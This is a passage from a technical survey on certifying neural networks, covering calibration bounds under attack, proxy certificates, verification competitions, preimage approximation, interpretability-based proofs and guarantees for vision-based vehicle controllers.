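The expected calibration error is harder to bound. A small change in confidence can move an answer into another band, where its error might add to or cancel the errors of other answers. Emde and colleagues treat finding the worst case as an optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of an answer with a band. The solver they use finds good solutions but can't prove that they are the best. They call the result "approximate" rather than an upper bound because the solver may have missed a worse case.

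Even so, the values it finds are alarming. The table gives them as percentages for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each is the lowest among networks whose certified accuracy was within three points of the best, and covers only answers certified at that radius.

| Training | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks against accuracy | 10.9 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| On attacks against the Brier score | 10.0 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 52.1 |
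| On attacks against calibration error | 10.1 | 27.2 | 42.2 | 47.1 |

At radius 0.5, the predictions are provably stable, but the bounds on confidence still allow an average calibration error of over 40 percentage points. Training on attacks against confidence helped at the larger radii, but made almost no difference on ImageNet.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, wanted a method for finished networks that requires no retraining and no smoothing. It divides answers into bands by confidence, and bounds the calibration error of each band under attack by the sum of three terms:

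measured gap + √( ln(2/α) / (2m) ) + L·R

The measured gap is the difference between average confidence and accuracy on unaltered calibration images. The square root is Hoeffding's margin for the m images in the band, and L is the steepest slope of the confidence score at any of those images. With a gap of 0.03, 400 images, α = 5%, L = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.068 + 0.05, or about 0.15.

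The bound on calibration error was tested on 11 collections of medical images, including blood cells, retinas and tissue samples, with three vision transformers and a ResNet-18, under attacks of radius 0.1. On the eight collections whose test images resembled the calibration images, the transformers' observed calibration error stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bands. When the calibration error measured on noisy or attacked images was used as the bound instead, it held in fewer than half of the bands. On the other three collections, all organ scans whose test images differ from the calibration images, results were much worse, and for the ResNet-18 the bound held in as few as 23% of bands.

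Two steps in the derivation allow this bound to fail more often than its stated α, which a true upper bound would not do. First, it uses the slope at an image in place of the steepest slope within a distance of 0.1, which Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. Second, Hoeffding's inequality accounts for an unlucky sample of images but not for right answers that an attack turns into wrong ones, so the sum leaves out some of the errors an attack causes. The bounds are also loose, differing from the observed error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for the two smaller transformers on the eight easier collections. Fillioux and colleagues reasonably describe the method as an exploratory first step.

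### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, mainly because people will take "guarantee" to mean more than the theorem proves. A user who hears that a model is certifiably robust may assume that its answers are right and no attack can succeed, and so neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues argue in part that a certificate covers only one way of measuring a change, while an attacker can use another. When all d pixel values change, an L2 radius of R covers changes of only up to R/√d each, and this limit shrinks as images get larger. Rotating a picture slightly can be a very large change by any of these measures, even if a person barely notices it. Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can use a certificate to learn where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to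 trusted users. This restriction helps less when the attacker has a copy of the network and can compute the certificates anyway.

They consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is still protection. They accept this, but expect that the false sense of security will often outweigh the protection. The second is that certificates are a research tool for specialists, who know the limits. They answer that the technology will spread to people who don't know the limits, and that researchers should explain them now.

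None of this shows a fault in the theorems, and the paper doesn't test how users react. I put more weight on the mismatch of distances, because it affects experts too. An operator can rely on a certified radius only after showing that attackers can't make larger changes, and it is hard to see how anyone could show this for a camera on a public road.

### Cheap certificates that hold on average

Smoothing is also too slow to run on every input of a busy system. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose replacing it with a cheap "proxy" that is allowed to be wrong at a limited rate. The proxy adds noise to the image once, runs the network once, and approves the answer if the confidence is above a threshold. An engineer sets the threshold with a calibration set, whose images don't need labels:

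1. Run the full smoothing certificate on every calibration image. An attack of size r can change the answer only on images that fail to get a certificate.
2. Add noise once to each calibration image and record the network's confidence.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves sufficiently few of the images without a certificate.

Suppose the proxy may make a false approval on at most 5% of inputs, meaning that the attack changes the answer and the proxy approves it anyway. An attacker can also alter the image to make approval more likely, so the rate on calibration images has to be lower than 5%. The comparison of noise clouds shows how much lower. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, it must be at most

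Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%

The limit is 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. Because the method adds one imaginary false approval to the count, meeting the 0.08% limit takes about 1,200 calibration images even if the proxy makes no mistakes. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500, and their table has no result for the basic method at radius 0.75.

At r = 0.14 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the full certificate covered 70.1% of images and took 2,000 runs per image. The proxy check passed 56.1%. The check itself takes one run and finding the smoothed classifier's answer takes another 50, so the whole procedure needs about 39 times fewer runs. Running the full certificate only on images that fail the proxy check raises coverage to 72.4%, but reduces computation only by a factor of 2.4. This coverage is slightly higher than the full certificate's because it includes some of the proxy's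 false positives. At r = 0.5, the proxy check passed 29.0% of images, while the full certificate covered 54.7%. The proxy also worked less well on a classifier of news articles. When an attacker could insert three words or word fragments, 23.9% of articles passed the proxy check, while the full certificate covered 61.8%.

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, future inputs and the added noise. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs and false approvals make up 5% of all inputs, then about 9% of its approvals are false. The measured rate of false approvals at r = 0.14 was lower, at 2.3% of all inputs. False approvals may also cluster in a few classes.

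The bigger problem is that the 5% limit assumes an attacker can alter each image but can't choose which images the system receives. The original images have to come from the same source as the calibration set. Someone who can submit any photograph could pick an image on which the proxy fails and submit it repeatedly. The 5% limit would no longer hold, though a pointwise certificate still would, apart from its small failure probability. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where an occasional false approval does little harm, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the certificate that takes more computation.

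## Finding and measuring a network's failure regions

A certified radius covers the neighbourhood of one input. An engineer may want to prove that a larger set of inputs contains no failures, or to find where in that set the failures lie. Both tasks start from a verification query, which checks whether any input in a stated set makes the network produce a forbidden output. Such an input is called a violation or counterexample. A query can also test a monitor's warnings. If the monitor is itself a neural network, an engineer can join it to the classifier and forbid the combination "the answer is not 'stop' and the warning is off". A proof that no violation exists then shows that the monitor catches every misreading in the input set.

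A network can violate the written requirement without being mistaken. If the query allows large enough changes to a photograph of a worn 50 sign, some of the altered images will look like an 80, and answering "80" for them is correct even though it violates the requirement. A network can also misread thousands of snowy signs that no query covers. The methods below find only the part of the failure region that someone has described in advance.

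### Solving a query by splitting

The small network from the previous section answers "stop" if h₁ − h₂ is positive, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Around x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, interval bounds can prove that the answer stays the same only if each input changes by less than 0.15.

Suppose each input can change by up to 0.25, so x₁ lies between 0.35 and 0.85 and x₂ between 0.05 and 0.55. Then h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.8, which only shows that h₁ − h₂ is at least −0.4. The sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, so there are two cases.

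1. **h₂ is active (x₁ ≥ x₂).** Then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
2. **h₂ is inactive (x₁ < x₂).** Then h₂ = 0, and h₁ − h₂ = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4.

The answer is "stop" in both cases, so the query has no violation.

Branch and bound automates this argument. The program first computes quick bounds for the whole input set. If they don't settle the query, it picks a unit that could be active or inactive, splits the problem in two, and computes new bounds for each half. It discards a half once the bounds rule out a violation there, and stops if it finds an actual violation. When every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and the program can settle that piece exactly. The method therefore eventually finishes on any ReLU network, but n undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ pieces. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the range of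 an input often works better than splitting units.

### Why no known method is fast on every query

A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, the task is to set variables to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". For this clause, the unit

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. A verification query lets each input take any value from 0 to 1, so the network also needs to detect fractions. For each variable, it computes

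ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let one output add up the clause terms and another add up the variable terms, and forbid both outputs from being 0 together. A violation is then exactly a solution to the puzzle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of 100 networks built this way, with up to 100 variables.

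Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding a verification query is NP-complete, according to *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), so a polynomial-time method exists only if P = NP. Any program that answered all such queries quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it.

Measuring the failure region exactly is even harder. In the puzzle network, each solution is one violating input, so counting the violations means counting the solutions. Such counting problems make up a class called #P. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that listing all the inputs with a given output property is #P-hard. This means the task is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and it might remain hard even if P = NP.

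The NP-completeness and #P-hardness results still hold after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, because their proofs translate one problem into another without using the hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Since the network for a puzzle needs only one unit per clause and two per variable, the hypothesis implied that the worst queries take time exponential in the number of units, but that lower bound is now unsupported. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't automatically give a faster verifier, because translating a query into 3-SAT can take far more variables than the network has units, which could cancel the gain.

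Hardness in the worst case says little about typical queries. Three programs in the 2025 competition solved all 100 puzzle networks.

### What verification programs can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between verification programs. In 2025, seven programs competed on 16 regular groups of queries and nine additional ones. Each query had a time limit, and the limits within a group could total at most six hours. Programs earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

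The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds computed on a graphics card. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries, or 95%. The 1,080 queries about two tiny sentence classifiers with 30 inputs inflate this average. All 124 unsolved queries involved image classifiers. The table shows the winner's results on some of the regular and additional groups. "Inputs" means the number of input values that can vary in the benchmark.

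| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small images, fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
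| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard its queries are to solve. The program solved every query for VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, though some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. It failed to solve 75 queries for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The designers of the vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet groups had removed the queries that a simple method could prove, so the solved fractions for these groups would be higher on unselected images.

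The programs have become much faster on the ACAS Xu queries. Some took days when researchers first posed them, and others never finished. In 2025, three programs solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per query. The traffic-sign results are less encouraging. The queries allowed each pixel value to change by 1 to 15 steps, and the program found a violation in 43 of 45 cases and proved no network safe. A sign usually stays readable after such changes, so most of these violations are probably real mistakes.

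A program can also succeed because the query is very narrow. In one group of queries about indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. PyRAT, a program from a French research institute, solved all 100 queries under the stricter of the competition's two scoring rules.

### Wrong proofs

A program can wrongly report that it has proved a property. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition under two rules, because rounding can make the same input violate a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another. The table shows how many regular-track answers were wrong, or lacked a valid counterexample, under each rule.

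| Program | No tolerance for rounding | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and refining points, and if it finds none, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. Under the more tolerant rule, 403 of its errors were on the sentence classifiers, which have only 30 inputs. A search that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence that none exists, even for small networks.

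NeuralSAT and CORA do attempt proofs, but both declared some unsafe queries safe. In one group of 50 queries, each had a violation planted where ordinary searches would miss it. NeuralSAT found 30 of the violations and wrongly declared 12 of the other 20 queries safe. CORA found none and wrongly declared 18 safe. The winner found all 50, although its own team had designed the test. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require programs to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

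### Enclosing the violations

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how large the failure region is. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce one of them, so the preimage of the forbidden outputs contains every violation.

In the two-input example, let each input change by up to 0.35. Now x₁ lies between 0.25 and 0.95 and x₂ between −0.05 and 0.65. A violation requires h₂ ≥ h₁, where h₁ is still x₁ + x₂. Write z for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.4 and 1. In this range, ReLU(z) is always at least z and at most (z + 0.4)/1.4. Replacing h₂ by each of these straight lines gives two shapes:

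- **Inner shape:** if z ≥ x₁ + x₂, the input is certainly a violation. This simplifies to x₂ ≤ 0, a strip that covers 7.1% of the square of inputs.
- **Outer shape:** every violation satisfies (z + 0.4)/1.4 ≥ x₁ + x₂. This simplifies to x₂ ≤ (1 − x₁)/6, which covers 16.7% of the square.

The true share must lie between 7.1% and 16.7%. Splitting on whether h₂ is active determines the share. When h₂ is active, the violations are exactly the inputs with x₂ ≤ 0, and when it is inactive there are none, so the true share is 7.1%.

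Zhang and colleagues' program, PREMAP, does this for larger networks. It approximates the preimage from inside or outside with polytopes (flat-sided shapes), and keeps splitting the piece with the largest gap between the polytope and the preimage. Stopping it early still gives valid inner or outer shapes. They tested it on a network with two inputs and 20 ReLU units that assigns positions to one of four parking spaces. An exact method took about 52 minutes for each space, while PREMAP took about a second. PREMAP's inner shapes covered 92–96% of the true area, and the area of its outer shapes was 106–110% of the true area.

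Splitting inputs doesn't work for images, because halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. PREMAP can split on units instead, but it performs poorly on convolutional networks, which have many more units. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) introduced PREMAP2, which chooses units better and skips unnecessary calculations. They tested it on traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels with a patch, from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, that could contain anything. The task was to enclose at least 90% of the patch contents that leave the network's answer unchanged. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 did this for 70% of cases on a convolutional network, compared with 36% for PREMAP. On a fully connected network, the figures were 85% and 50%.

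Each patch has between 27 and 108 adjustable values, so the method is still far from handling changes to a whole photograph. But it can compare different parts of an image. On one speed-limit sign, patches near the digit 5 were slightly more likely to change the network's answer than patches elsewhere.

Preimages can also show where a network signals "don't know". Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on a network with two inputs and an extra output for unfamiliar points. PREMAP2 covered 90% of the region that the network accepts as familiar in seven seconds, and in three seconds it found a shape that contains the whole region and is at most 10% larger. The network provably flags every point outside that shape, but the proof doesn't address whether those points should be flagged.

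### What the percentages mean

Every input in an inner shape provably produces the stated outputs, but the percentages are less certain. They depend on volumes that take too much computation to calculate exactly in many dimensions, so both programs estimate them from random points. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method never wrongly approves a claim such as "at least 90% of these inputs get the right answer", but the proof holds only if the volumes are exact. Björklund and colleagues add confidence intervals, which were usually less than one percentage point wide with 2,000 sample points.

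Random sampling alone is much simpler if only the percentage of inputs that violate the property is needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 random inputs give that percentage to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The polytopes are worth computing because they show where the violations are.

A share of volume, such as the 7.1% in the small example, equals the rate of violations only if every input in the region is equally likely. PREMAP2 lets the user give some inputs more weight. A method from the Vienna University of Technology starts from uncertainty about the input and calculates how likely each range of outputs is. According to TU Wien Informatics' *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025), it divides the input space into regions small enough to analyze precisely, and can sometimes rule out an error completely. It works only for small networks. Daniel Kapla,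 one of its developers, says that applying it to a model like ChatGPT would take an unimaginable amount of computing power.

### Finding most of the violations

Marzari and colleagues give up certainty about the shapes to make them easier to find. Their method, RF-ProVe, looks for boxes that consist almost entirely of inputs with the property of interest, which can be a violation:

1. Draw random inputs, run the network, and label each as a violation or not.
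2. Train many decision trees on these labels. Each tree divides the input space into boxes by asking whether one input value is above or below some number.
3. Keep the boxes in which every sampled input was a violation.
4. Draw n new inputs from each box and discard the box if any of them is not a violation.

Suppose the method should have at most a chance δ of accepting a box in which less than a fraction R of the inputs are violations. By the same calculation that gave the bound for 1,000 calibration answers without an error, n must be at least

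ln(δ) / ln(R)

For R = 99% and δ = 5%, this is 299 inputs. If the standard must hold for 1,000 candidate boxes together, the Bonferroni correction raises it to 986. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or how many input variables it has, which is the main advantage over polytopes.

The published algorithm doesn't draw a new sample if a box already contains n of the original inputs. This is a weakness. The trees chose the box because those inputs were violations, so the inputs aren't independent evidence. Always drawing new inputs would fix this with little extra computation.

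Engineers can use such boxes to repair a network. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to mark the states from which a robot can stay safe forever. The network must never mark a state that is already unsafe, or one from which the robot's next state is unmarked. The usual training method searches for violations near its current guesses and can miss whole regions of them. When an exact verifier finds a missed violation, training resumes, and this cycle can repeat many times.

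Clement and colleagues use boxes to find where the violations cluster, check each sampled state exactly, and train on the real violations. The exact verifier still gives the final proof, so an imperfect box slows the process but doesn't weaken the guarantee. They could generally certify larger regions than the earlier method could, and certification took less time. They also used a certified network to override unsafe commands to a small racing car, which then broke no safety constraint on a real track. The formal guarantee for the car assumes that a learned model of its motion under the backup controller is exactly right, which is never true for a real car.

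### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Branch and bound uses no knowledge of what a network has learned, so someone who understands the network's method may be able to prove more with less computation. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The right answer in this task has an exact formula, so every violation is a mistake and a proof can bound the true error rate.

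With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this becomes impossible for longer lists. The network's internal workings suggest a shorter proof. It gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. One can prove that this works by checking a few numbers at a time and bounding the influence of the rest. For three numbers, there are only 262,144 ordered choices to check.

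The shorter proof is less precise because the analyst has to assume the worst about everything it leaves unchecked. Suppose an analyst proves that the largest number gets at least 80% of the attention. Full attention to that number would put the right answer 10 points ahead, and full attention to the other numbers could put the right answer at most 30 points behind. The right answer then leads by at least 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points. If the analyst uses a shorter argument and can prove only that the largest number gets at least 70% of the attention, the bound is 7 − 9 = −2, so the proof fails even though the network may be right every time.

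Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations of its workings led to tighter bounds. A proof can therefore also test an explanation. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their explanation gave a proof that ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues got no useful bound from earlier explanations of the same kind of network.

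A threefold saving is small, and these networks are tiny. Gross and colleagues identify small errors with no apparent structure as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. A proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and these allowances add up from one part of the network to the next.

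## Why guarantees are hard for high-dimensional perception

Verification programs do well on the ACAS Xu networks partly because those networks take only five numbers as input, and an engineer can write down what the output should be for a given range of those numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Guarantees for networks that process camera images face four obstacles: nobody can specify the right answer for every image, small changes to many pixels add up, there are too few examples of rare conditions, and errors repeat from one image to the next.

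### A generator in place of the camera

Nobody can define the set of all images of a car five metres ahead. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) settle for a requirement that a program can check: the network must be right on every image of such a car that a particular generator can produce. The generator is another neural network. Its inputs are the state of the world, such as the distance to the car, and a few latent variables, which are numbers that stand for everything else that can vary.

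*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline from a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from the originals. They used 10,000 flight simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of one runway. They then joined the generator to the controller, so the combined network had four inputs instead of 128 pixels, two for the aircraft's state and two latent variables.

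1. They divided the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verification program bounded the steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables.
3. The equations of motion then gave all the cells that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Repeating this showed which starting cells could lead off the runway.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft gets near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Dividing the range of each of the 128 pixels in the same way would have created about 10²⁶⁹ cells.

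The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) had already reported sequences of image disturbances that make a taxiing network steer the aircraft off the taxiway. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the generator doesn't produce such disturbances. Katz and colleagues also excluded the outer fifth of each latent variable's range, where the generator often produced flawed images. To check that the generator still covered enough, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. This is a sensible test, but the training images all show the same stretch of runway.

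Each step of the method overestimates where the aircraft can go, and these overestimates accumulate. Cai and colleagues reduced them by joining several time steps into one large network. The earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. They also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle using images of 32 by 32 pixels. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and a grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells.

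In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) solved all of the grey version and most of the colour version. For the colour version, they replaced the GAN with a "world model" whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions.

| Images and generator | Method | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved |
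|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, GAN | Akinwande | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. The network probably did not cause most of the failures. At its maximum deceleration of 7.9 m/s², the car needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s, and in about 32% of the starting states no controller could stop it in time.

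The grey version took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, for images about 50 times smaller than a 224 by 224 photograph. More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original distance-reading network with a simpler one. The original had a lower average error (0.17 metres instead of 0.38), but in ten hours of computing they could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the simpler network.

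No theorem shows that the world model matches what a real camera produces, and its training images came from a driving simulator. Proving a match would require defining the set of real images, and the generator was meant to make that definition unnecessary. The generator still helps because anyone can test whether it reproduces new photographs. The overall argument then combines statistical evidence about the generator with a worst-case guarantee about everything after it.

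### Bounding the error a controller can tolerate

A perception contract avoids describing images at all. It states how wrong the network's estimate of the world may be before the vehicle is in danger. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a set R of safe states. Let h(x, e) be the estimate that the network produces in state x and environment e, where the environment includes things like weather. The contract M gives each state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and it must meet two conditions:

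- **Conformance:** for every state x in R and every environment e in a chosen range, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the vehicle is in R and the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the next state is also in R.

A vehicle that starts in R then never leaves it. Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and R contains the states where the car is within 1 metre of the centre. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated distance. If the estimate is x + u, where u is the error, the next distance is

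x − (x + u)/2 = (x − u)/2

This controller stays within 1 metre as long as the network's error is at most 1 metre in either direction. The proof doesn't involve pixels, and it shows that the controller can tolerate quite an inaccurate network.

The conformance condition still depends on the pixels. According to Miao and colleagues, engineers check conformance on data rather than proving it, because a real vision system is too complex and depends on its environment in too many ways. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) proves a bound on the error near the training data, but it assumes enough smoothness, which is hard to establish for photographs. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to automatic landing.

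Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the car is driving. Because the true state is then unknown, they reverse the contract to find every state that could have produced the current estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If the network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away and the true distance could be anywhere from 14 to 23 metres, the controller uses 14. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had broken a safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and increased the average journey time by only 2.8%. They attribute the other 12 failures to violations of conformance, which can occur because they learned the sets of possible states from data.

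### Small changes to many pixels

An attacker may change every pixel value in an image by a small amount ε. A 224 by 224 color photograph has 150,528 values, so the L2 size of this change is ε√150,528, or about 388ε. Randomized smoothing with noise of σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies certifies an L2 radius of at most 1.60. It can therefore cover changing every value by at most 1.60/388 = 0.004, about one of the 255 steps between black and white.

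For an image with d values and a fixed noise level, the largest ε that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Theorems from 2020 show that other kinds of noise can't avoid this. The main argument is short:

1. Smoothing can certify a change only if the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap enough.
2. Suppose the attacker adds ε to some values and subtracts it from the others. Someone who knows this pattern can add up all the pixel values, reversing the sign of those that the attacker lowered. The attack shifts this sum by dε.
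3. Independent noise with standard deviation σ makes the sum fluctuate by about σ√d, because much of the noise cancels out. If the noise is correlated between pixels, the attacker can still find a pattern for which the fluctuation is no larger, since σ√d is the root-mean-square fluctuation over all patterns.
4. The shift is therefore ε√d/σ times the fluctuation. When ε is much larger than σ/√d, the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, and smoothing can't certify the change.

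The strongest objection to this argument is that σ can grow with resolution. Doubling an image's height and width in pixels quadruples d, which halves the certifiable ε at a fixed σ. But a network can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise, so it can tolerate twice the σ. The two effects cancel if the extra pixels only show the same scene in finer detail, so high resolution is not a problem in itself. The guarantee is still weak at ordinary resolutions, though. Covering a change of eight steps in every value of a 224 by 224 image would take noise with σ of at least 3.8, almost four times the difference between black and white.

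These theorems do not apply to methods that use the network's weights, such as the interval bounds in GOOD. Another way to avoid them is to add noise to a few physical quantities, such as brightness or camera angle, instead of to the pixels. Then d is the number of those quantities, but the certificate no longer covers arbitrary changes to pixels.

Exhaustive testing becomes impractical at far fewer dimensions than perception inputs typically have. Dutta and colleagues consider dense sampling intractable above about ten dimensions. Testing every combination of ten values in each of ten dimensions takes ten billion tests.

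### Too few examples of rare conditions

Statistical guarantees work for images of any size and without a formula for the right answer, but they require a lot of data. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. With one failure, the required number rises to about 4.7 million. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces three million in 42 hours, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so they are not independent trials. If the scene changes enough for one independent trial per minute, three million trials take 50,000 hours, or almost six years of continuous driving. Even this target isn't very strict, since at 20 images a second it allows a failure every 14 hours on average.

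Rare conditions require even more trials. If one trial in a thousand takes place on a snowy night, certifying the same rate for snowy nights takes about three billion trials in total, unless engineers deliberately test on such nights.

An average over all conditions can be badly misleading. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. They used 11,108 images to estimate how often the network reports one position when the aircraft is in another, and replaced the camera and network with a table of these rates. They then used a program for analysing random processes to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This method works for a network of any size and needs no generator, but it assumes that the images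 are independent draws from a source that never changes.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a separate table for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline within 40 time steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead:

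| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for darkness. Finer divisions would reveal more such differences, but some cells would be empty.

Even the undivided data are too sparse to rule out some dangerous mistakes. Only 398 of the 11,108 images showed the aircraft at the far left of the taxiway, and the network never mistook one of these for a position on the right. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, one such mistake can steer the aircraft off the taxiway. Zero mistakes in 398 images is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75%, but the team's confidence intervals omit every kind of mistake that didn't appear in the data.

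### Errors that repeat

Combining sensors can reduce the amount of data needed, but this relies on their failures being independent. If a camera and a radar each fail once in 1,000 trials, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. About 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to certify each sensor's rate. But suppose a certain kind of fog blinds both once in 10,000 trials. The joint failure rate is then at least 100 times the one-in-a-million target, and there is a 74% chance that this fog never appears in 3,000 trials. Certifying the joint rate without assuming independence takes three million trials.

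The same problem arises when a system retries with a new image. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects 17.9% of TaxiNet's images, and the system then takes another. Their model treats each attempt as independent, so the chance of three rejections in a row is 0.179³, or 0.6%. But if an image fails the check because it is dark, the next one will be dark too.

Many monitors change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and warn if the answer changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out which errors this kind of check can't detect, using models that read numbers from charts. Suppose a bar shows 40 and the model always reads 5 too high. It answers 45 whatever the colours or fonts, so redrawing the chart in a new style doesn't reveal the error.

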